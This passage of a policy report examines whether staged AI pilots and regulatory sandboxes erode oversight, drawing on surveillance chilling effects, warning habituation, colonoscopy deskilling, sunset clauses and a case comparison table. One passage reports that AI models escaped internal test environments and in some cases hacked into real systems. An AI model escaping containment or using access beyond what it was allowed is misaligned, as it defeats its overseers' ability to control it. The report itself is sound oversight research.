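In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, showing that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet communications on a vast scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then avoided reading about subjects that might attract the government's attention. The study used monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles. The articles' subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, came from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

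Penney removed the article on Hamas from the main analysis because its readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza. Total monthly views of the other 47 articles dropped by nearly 700,000, or about 24%, immediately after the leaks. They had been rising by about 41,000 each month before the leaks, but afterwards they fell by about 26,000 each month until the study ended.

Surveillance can't account for all of the immediate drop, because total traffic to English Wikipedia fell by about 15% at the same time. Penney therefore compared the 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with 23 articles on security agencies and related subjects. With a correction for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last, views of the terrorism articles fell by 25% and views of the security articles by 7%. Without it, the figures were 26% and 19%. The extra drop for terrorism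 articles was about 18 percentage points with the correction and seven without it. Penney calls the 19% fall statistically insignificant, but the paper's table gives it a p-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have drawn readers to articles on terrorism just before the leaks, which would make the later decline look larger. Even so, the reversal in the trend is hard to reconcile with rapid habituation. If readers had soon got used to the idea of surveillance, page views should have recovered over the following 14 months.

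But page views don't track individuals. Some readers may have found the same information elsewhere, and others may have lost interest in terrorism. The study also measured a response to news about surveillance, not to surveillance itself, which had begun before June 2013 without most people knowing. A staged pilot of police cameras or AI agents usually shocks people less than such news, so they might get used to it more easily.

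A lasting change in behaviour also does not mean that people still object. Penney warns that people who avoid reading about terrorism and security will be less informed when the public debates those subjects. Surveillance could therefore weaken opposition even among people who never get used to it, by making them more careful about what they read and say.

Later research has found less dramatic effects. *How we browse* (2021) found that people who had agreed to let researchers record their web browsing for 14 days did not browse significantly more or less in the second week than in the first. This comparison would have missed any change that began as soon as people signed up and stayed constant. *How need- and norm-based motives for digital communication mitigate the chilling effects* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2025) describes the effects found in earlier research as "often small".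 Its own survey of 898 Swiss-German internet users found that people who were more aware of data collection were more likely to hold back online. Most Swiss internet users report holding back at least occasionally (Daoust-Braun, 2026), so people have evidently not become fully used to online tracking, even after decades of it.

Surveys at a single point in time can't show whether people hold back less over the years. Experiments can follow the same people, but they often have to remind participants about surveillance to produce an effect. In a study of 827 Swiss internet users, for example, Festic, Buchi and colleagues exposed participants to accounts of data monitoring and then measured how far they held back from legitimate communication. This is a good way to study reminders, but people are more likely to get used to a camera when nobody mentions it, so a lasting reaction to reminders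 would not rule out habituation.

### Security warnings and fading attention

Attention to repeated warnings can fade within days. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Participants' attention declined over the week, though it partly recovered between days.

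The brain may respond less to a familiar warning simply because the warning takes less effort to understand, so a weaker response doesn't prove that someone is making worse decisions. The researchers therefore ran a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions mobile apps requested. By the end, people heeded the warnings substantially less often.

Participants who saw warnings that varied in appearance also became less careful, but much more slowly, and they still heeded the warnings at a high rate after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that such changes led people to heed warnings "20 percent more of the time". This could mean an increase from, say, 50% to 60% or from 50% to 70%, but either would be useful for a change that is so easy to make.

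The same technique might help people who approve an AI agent's actions. But if one request in a thousand is dangerous and every request looks a little different, reviewers can't use appearance to tell which one to refuse. They might also get used to the variation itself over a period longer than three weeks.

Reserving a distinctive format for the riskiest requests would probably help more. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, on how getting used to ordinary notifications makes people less responsive to security warnings. This can happen even when people consciously know the difference between the two. Making security warnings look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the effect.

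This finding suggests that a small pilot may not protect reviewers' attention. A doctor who checks only ten AI prescription renewals a day may already have dismissed a hundred routine alerts in the clinic's other software. If the renewals look like those alerts, the doctor may be inattentive from the first day. Similar carry-over might help explain why most testers of a coding agent approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

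The loss of attention is also easier to repair than many other losses in oversight, such as a regulator losing the legal power to suspend an agent. Attention partly recovers overnight, so shorter shifts or regular changes of reviewer might restore some of it.

### Polish endoscopists without their AI

Even an attentive reviewer may lose the skill needed to do the work without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist, a doctor using a camera on a flexible tube, examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can point out suspicious areas on the screen. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

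Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Across 1,443 patients, the share in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

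The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, or 16 to 105 patients per 1,000 (HMP Global Learning Network). The study is the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, according to a commentary in the journal that published it, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025).

The study was observational, so something other than AI might have caused the decline. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced were different, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, once the centres had the software, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. This makes it less likely that doctors chose AI for certain kinds of patient. But random assignment in the second period can't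 rule out other changes between the two periods, such as heavier workloads or different staffing. A group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have made the comparison much stronger.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experienced endoscopists to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to letting the software search, so they looked less carefully when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues refer to a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which covers both possibilities.

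The difference matters when ending a pilot, because doctors who have become less careful might recover quickly once they know that the AI isn't coming back, whereas those who have lost skill would need retraining. The Polish centres were still using AI for other patients, so their results don't show how the doctors would have performed if the centres had removed it altogether.

Research on the question is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted detection. Both learning and deskilling are plausible. Software that marks a growth the doctor has just overlooked gives immediate feedback, much like the feedback that helped programmers find more hidden faults in an agent's code. But doctors may search less if the software marks everything before they have looked.

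A pilot can be designed to show which effect is stronger. Staff could continue to do a random share of cases without AI, and the organisation could compare their results over time with those of staff who never use it. The unaided cases would also keep people in practice. This would be somewhat less efficient, and patients in the unaided cases might miss the benefit of the AI. But the organisation would learn whether its staff could still take over if the regulator stopped the pilot.

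If the Polish result holds up, even a short pilot can also make a technology harder to remove. Three months is at the short end of the usual range for a regulatory sandbox test. But a limited trial would at least leave other doctors who had never depended on the software.

### From individuals to regulators

These studies followed people who lived with a technology or used it, not officials deciding whether to restrict it. Someone who stops noticing a camera has not consented to it by doing so, and can still complain, vote for a ban or support a court case. The household that left the Helsinki experiment did so after six months, well after concern among the participants had levelled off.

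Some people stop worrying because they have given up. Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that some people conclude they have already lost all their privacy and can't do anything about it. They might welcome a law that restored some of it. People who accept one kind of surveillance don't necessarily accept others. CNN cites Pew Research Center surveys in which slightly more than half of Americans accepted security cameras at work, but only about a quarter accepted smart thermostats that gathered data on their movements at home.

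Organisations can also object when individuals have gone quiet. In March 2015, nine organisations, including the foundation that runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over its internet surveillance. A judge dismissed the case that October because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring it, and did not rule on whether the surveillance was lawful. The standing rule that stopped them at that stage would have applied however strongly Wikipedia's readers felt about the surveillance.

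Individual habituation can weaken legal power fairly directly. Hartzog and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, argue that privacy law bases its limits on surveillance on people's expectations, which fall as people get used to being watched. A court that protects only reasonable expectations of privacy may then protect less, even if its judges are as careful as before. This argument applies best to laws that use such a test. South Wales Police lost its facial recognition case largely because its rules gave officers too much discretion, and public familiarity with cameras would not have fixed that.

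Hartzog and colleagues also acknowledge that privacy laws are becoming "more robust than ever", though they think these laws do little to slow the spread of surveillance. People can therefore become more used to surveillance while legislators strengthen the formal powers to control it. *Surveillance Normalization* (2023) draws on psychological studies to warn that monitoring during the COVID-19 pandemic could make the public more favourable to government surveillance generally. That concern is reasonable, but to weaken oversight, a change in public attitudes would still have to affect what legislators, judges or regulators do.

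Officials can become habituated too. An inspector who has read 300 routine incident reports may well read the next one less carefully. Research on security warnings is probably a better guide to this than the Helsinki experiment. But a decision to suspend a trial often involves several people, written rules and outside pressure. California's regulator, for example, barred Waymo from freeways even though nobody had been hurt.

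Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments are more relevant because some participants worked at NASA, but the participants weren't deciding whether to stop someone else's trial. A more direct test would give regulators the same report of a serious AI error and ask whether they would suspend the trial. Half would first read a long series of uneventful monthly reports. The researchers would have to tell both groups the agent's true error rate, so that the uneventful reports wouldn't be a good reason to be less alarmed.

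## What separates trials that weakened oversight from those that did not

The table scores each case on the five parts of oversight. The scores describe what changed during or after a trial, whether or not the trial caused it. "Mixed" includes cases with no clear change overall. Finance, medicine and public cameras each have two rows because trials within each field turned out differently.

| Case | Legal power | Information | Attention and skill | Willingness to act | Ability to stop |
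|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah prescriptions | Mixed: rules waived, later contracts stricter | Stronger: state published agreement rates | Unknown: nobody measured reviewers' care | Mixed: refused to suspend, then tightened terms | Unknown: untested |
| Coding agents | Unknown: no regulator involved | Stronger: usage data and planted errors | Weaker: fewer refusals late in a session | Unknown: not studied | Mixed: automated checks help, some actions irreversible |
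| Driverless cars in California | Stronger: can now limit roads and fleets | Stronger: companies must report stalled cars | Unknown: no data on officials | Mixed: slow with Cruise, firmer with Waymo | Mixed: more riders, but other transport remains |
| British financial sandbox | Mixed: brief relief, then a full licence | Stronger: a report after each test | Mixed: staff learned, but tests took up their time | Unknown: no enforcement data | Stronger: every test had an exit plan |
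| Canadian crypto waivers | Weaker: temporary waivers became lasting | Unknown: reasons for terms unpublished | Unknown: not studied | Weaker: tolerated apparent breaches | Weaker: stopping meant closing firms |
| AI sandbox laws | Mixed: EU keeps its rules, US bill would speed repeal | Unknown: few finished trials | Unknown: few finished trials | Unknown: few finished trials | Unknown: few finished trials |
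| FDA accelerated approval | Stronger: new powers in 2022 | Mixed: trials compulsory, many late | Unknown: not studied | Mixed: more withdrawals, but lenient with Sarepta | Weaker: patients and doctors came to rely on drugs |
| FDA Pre-Cert | Mixed: found gaps, gained no powers | Stronger: tested a new review on mock cases | Stronger: staff learned what company reviews miss | Unknown: nothing to enforce | Mixed: nobody depended on it |
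| Space Shuttle | Weaker: safety rules waived repeatedly | Weaker: fewer problems reported upwards | Weaker: safety staff cut | Weaker: engineers had to prove danger | Mixed: other faults still halted flights |
| London facial recognition | Mixed: courts set limits, statute pending | Mixed: better figures, mostly from police | Unknown: not measured since 2019 | Weaker: critics must now justify a ban | Weaker: a ban would mean fewer arrests |
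| French event cameras | Mixed: permission lapsed, then widened | Mixed: outside review, future unclear | Unknown: not studied | Weaker: extended despite doubtful results | Unknown: reliance not measured |
| Home cameras, warnings and medical AI | Unknown: no regulator involved | Unknown: not studied | Weaker: warnings ignored, fewer growths found | Unknown: subjects weren't regulators | Unknown: skill loss uncertain |

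Officials usually learned something from these trials but rarely became more willing to act on it. Information grew stronger in five rows and weaker in one, while willingness to act grew weaker in four and clearly stronger in none. The willingness scores are the most open to dispute because they depend on inferring motives from decisions. The most unknowns are in attention and skill, although experiments give good reason to expect losses there.

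Several features of a trial might explain the differences, but with only ten deployments, a feature could easily match the outcomes by coincidence. A feature unrelated to the outcome, with a 50% chance of matching it in each deployment, would match in at least eight of ten about 5% of the time. With six such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 29%. The exceptions to each pattern therefore deserve as much attention as the cases that fit.

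### Who can stop a trial

Oversight tends to weaken less when someone other than the operator can stop the trial. NASA and London's police ran their own trials and judged the results, and in both cases the burden of proof shifted to the people who objected. California's motor vehicle department, which doesn't run robotaxis, suspended Cruise's driverless service and barred Waymo from freeways. But Canada's securities regulators let apparent breaches pass even though they didn't run the crypto platforms.

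Whether the people judging a trial also started it may matter just as much. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of British government pilots, describes Earnings Top-Up, a benefit for low-paid workers without children. It was tested for several years but never went national, because a newly elected government preferred a minimum wage and tax credits. The American no-action letters also ended under a new director. California is again the exception, since its officials suspended permits that they themselves had granted.

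*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's decision in November 2026 to pause the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. The pause would last until Anthropic improved its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. The company had found that these filters fell short of the standard it thought more capable models needed. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

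In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, separate from the release pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate concerns the pace of research, so it is little help in judging whether pausing releases protects the public from misuse.

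Anthropic's pause is an exception to the pattern, because the company that stopped also stood to profit from continuing. But it is a weaker test of restraint than a withdrawal would be, because nobody yet depended on the unreleased models and the pause didn't cover those already on sale. The company's shares rose that day on news of the delays, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic also decides what standard its filters must meet and whether they meet it, so it could end the pause without convincing anyone else. Amodei himself argues that the government should be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk.

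### How often temporary permission becomes permanent

The largest count of temporary rules comes from France. By mid-2019 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, had counted 269 experiments with such rules since 2003 under a constitutional provision allowing them. Of the 116 that had finished, the authorities adopted 28 as general rules, about 18 of them unchanged, and abandoned 23. The count doesn't include outcomes for the other 65.

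Authorities abandoned 23 of the 51 experiments with a known outcome (45%), so trials don't always become permanent. The true share could be anywhere from 20% to 76%, depending on what happened to the 65 experiments whose outcome is unknown. Some of the 23 may also have ended for reasons unrelated to their results, since the count includes experiments that nobody evaluated. Officials probably didn't learn much from their finished experiments if they can't say what happened to more than half of them.

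Temporary security powers have lasted longer. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* recounts how Congress made permanent all but three of the expiring surveillance powers it had passed after the attacks of September 2001, then extended those three for about two months in December 2009 and for another year in February 2010. The three lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate couldn't agree on another extension. The French camera law also lapsed because of a legislative failure, which suggests that an automatic end date works best when legislators fail to act.

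A renewal debate doesn't guarantee a serious review. Britain's Parliament has made little use of these debates to examine the country's counter-terrorism powers, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. In 2016 one member complained that he hadn't heard how restrictions on terrorism suspects had worked over the previous five years. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that Australia's decision on whether to renew its special powers to question and detain people would depend on politics, whatever the official review found.

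On the other hand, PSA Parliaments' *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (2016) points out that renewal doesn't show that an end date has failed, because the power may be useful enough to keep. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, rejects the argument that temporary laws encourage legislators to overreach, because the argument treats a correlation as a cause. Both points apply to AI. Staged pilots are meant to be extended when they meet their targets, so a high renewal rate alone would not prove that oversight had weakened. Security powers are also a harsh comparison, because few politicians want to risk letting one expire shortly before an attack.

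An automatic stop can also fail, as the Shuttle's launch constraint did when one manager kept waiving it. California officials, however, did not need an automatic stop to restrict Waymo, and acted without waiting for any permit to expire.

### Decisions made before the results

Independent evaluators found serious problems in the London and French camera trials, but the authorities expanded the use of cameras anyway. England's health department did much the same, although it had far better evidence. *Policy experiments* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) examines three of the department's pilots from the late 2000s, using official documents and 31 interviews. Two of the pilots included large randomised trials, which assign people to the new service by chance, so differences in outcome are unlikely to reflect pre-existing differences between the groups.

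One trial recruited more than 1,300 people who needed social care and gave one group a budget to arrange it themselves, while the other group received the usual services. About halfway through, the minister announced that the whole country would get these budgets, which left one researcher "fairly gobsmacked". The budgets later proved less cost-effective and harder to run than officials had expected. When the evaluators presented a draft of their results, some people refused to believe it.

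The other trial tested equipment for monitoring over 6,000 patients at home. The department released favourable headline figures before the researchers had published their results, and the prime minister called the trial "a huge success". The published results showed fewer deaths and hospital admissions, but a later analysis found that the equipment wasn't a cost-effective addition to ordinary care.

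Ettelt and colleagues conclude that officials wanted the trials to demonstrate that a chosen policy worked, and had little interest in finding out whether it did. They studied only three pilots, which they chose with the department, so their findings can't show how common the problem is. Jowell's review suggests it wasn't rare. The review found well over 100 British pilots, finished or in progress, within about five years, and reported that some recent pilots had no real chance of influencing the policy. Jowell recommended against running a pilot when ministers had already made up their minds.

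This research suggests that some trials that appeared to erode oversight did not wear down officials' resistance, because the officials had already decided to expand the technology. The health department was committed to care budgets before its first results, and Utah's AI office was asking how to automate renewals before it had any patients. Such trials can still weaken oversight by making the earlier decision look as if it had been tested. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, warns that calling something an experiment may make it falsely appear objective.

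Defining success in advance should make this harder, because a pass mark makes a bad result harder to deny, though officials can still choose to overlook one. Accelerated approval has the clearest tests of any case in the table, and the FDA has withdrawn dozens of approvals. London's police set no pass mark and expanded after a poor evaluation. But Elevidys missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial and still won full approval. And California barred Waymo from freeways without having set a numerical limit on incursions into construction zones.

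Ranchordás notes that European legal systems generally expect an experimental law to state its aims, duration and evaluation criteria, but that governments haven't applied these requirements systematically. In one example of a sound design from the article, a government could raise the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on some motorways, then compare traffic and air quality with motorways that kept the old limit. A sandbox with one company and no comparison group can't separate the effect of the new rule from other causes.

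### Dependence and visible harm

Regulators found it hardest to act when stopping a product or service would have left its users without an alternative. The number of users seems to matter less. Waymo's many passengers had other ways to travel when California restricted it, and nobody lost a service when the FDA ended Pre-Cert. The few families using Sarepta's muscle-disease drugs saw no good alternative and fought to keep them.

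The lack of an alternative fits the cases better than any other feature. It also explains why Canada's regulators could not easily enforce their ordinary rules on the crypto platforms. Makena had no approved alternative either, but the FDA eventually withdrew it, so the lack of an alternative may delay action more than prevent it. This explanation comes from these same cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

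Visible harm usually prompts action. Arizona suspended Uber within days of a death, and NASA grounded the Shuttle for more than two years after Challenger. But the FDA let shipments of Elevidys resume for patients who could walk, even though several people had died. California acted against Waymo after a video of one car spread widely, though nobody had been hurt.

Anthropic's pause also followed publicly known incidents. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic and other companies had escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Regulators have more trouble with harm that nobody can see. A woman taking Makena could not tell that the injections were doing nothing. Only a trial with a comparison group could show that.

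### Five design measures and what they cost

Permission for a pilot should lapse on a fixed date unless somebody outside the team that runs it approves an extension and publishes the results that justify it. There is good evidence that an automatic lapse can end a permission when nobody acts, but only weak evidence that it leads to better decisions when somebody does. The main drawback is that a trial may end too soon. Jowell heard of pilots so short that their results were misleading signs of failure. An abrupt end could also hurt users, so the rules should allow a gradual one. A prescription service, for instance, could stop accepting new patients but give existing patients one last 90-day renewal while they find a doctor.

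The pass mark, and what happens if the agent misses it, should be fixed before the first case. The evidence for this is mixed, because officials sometimes ignore a failed test, but without a pass mark they don't even have to explain themselves. Even with a fixed mark, some agents will wrongly pass or fail by chance. Utah lets Legion's AI advance if doctors disagree with no more than four of its first 250 decisions. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass that test about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time. A larger sample would reduce both errors, but doctors would have to check more cases.

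Independent evaluators and other outsiders often find faults that a trial's sponsors miss or play down, as the academics did in London and the medical and pharmacy board members did in Utah. The evidence that decision-makers listen is much weaker. The rules should therefore forbid any announcement of expansion until the evaluation is public and the regulator has answered it in writing. This takes money and time, and companies have to let outsiders see confidential work, as some already do. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". Lifland, who thinks the company should slow down much more, supports making such access compulsory.

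The cases support capping the number of users to limit dependence fairly well, though only through comparisons between very different services. M-Pesa had no cap, and millions of people were using it by the time the Kenyan authorities reviewed it. The cap should probably be the number of users the old service could take back. If a region's doctors could absorb 2,000 extra renewals a month, the AI should handle no more than that until they can absorb more.

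Caps also limit what a regulator can learn. A thousand cases without harm can't rule out a rate of three in a thousand, so a cap that never rises would leave rare dangers undetected. Caps can also create political pressure to expand a trial. When Britain tested payments to keep teenagers in education, members of Parliament from neighbouring areas pressed for their constituents to get the money too. A regulator who intends to hold a cap needs to publish the conditions for raising it.

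Finally, staff should keep doing a random share of the work without AI. The evidence that they would otherwise get worse comes mainly from the Polish colonoscopy study, so it is suggestive at best, but this practice can take little time. If an AI handled 90,000 renewals a year and doctors did another 10,000 themselves at three minutes each, the doctors' share would take 500 hours, about a quarter of one doctor's working year. It would also keep a group of doctors ready to take over some of the work if the state switched the agent off.
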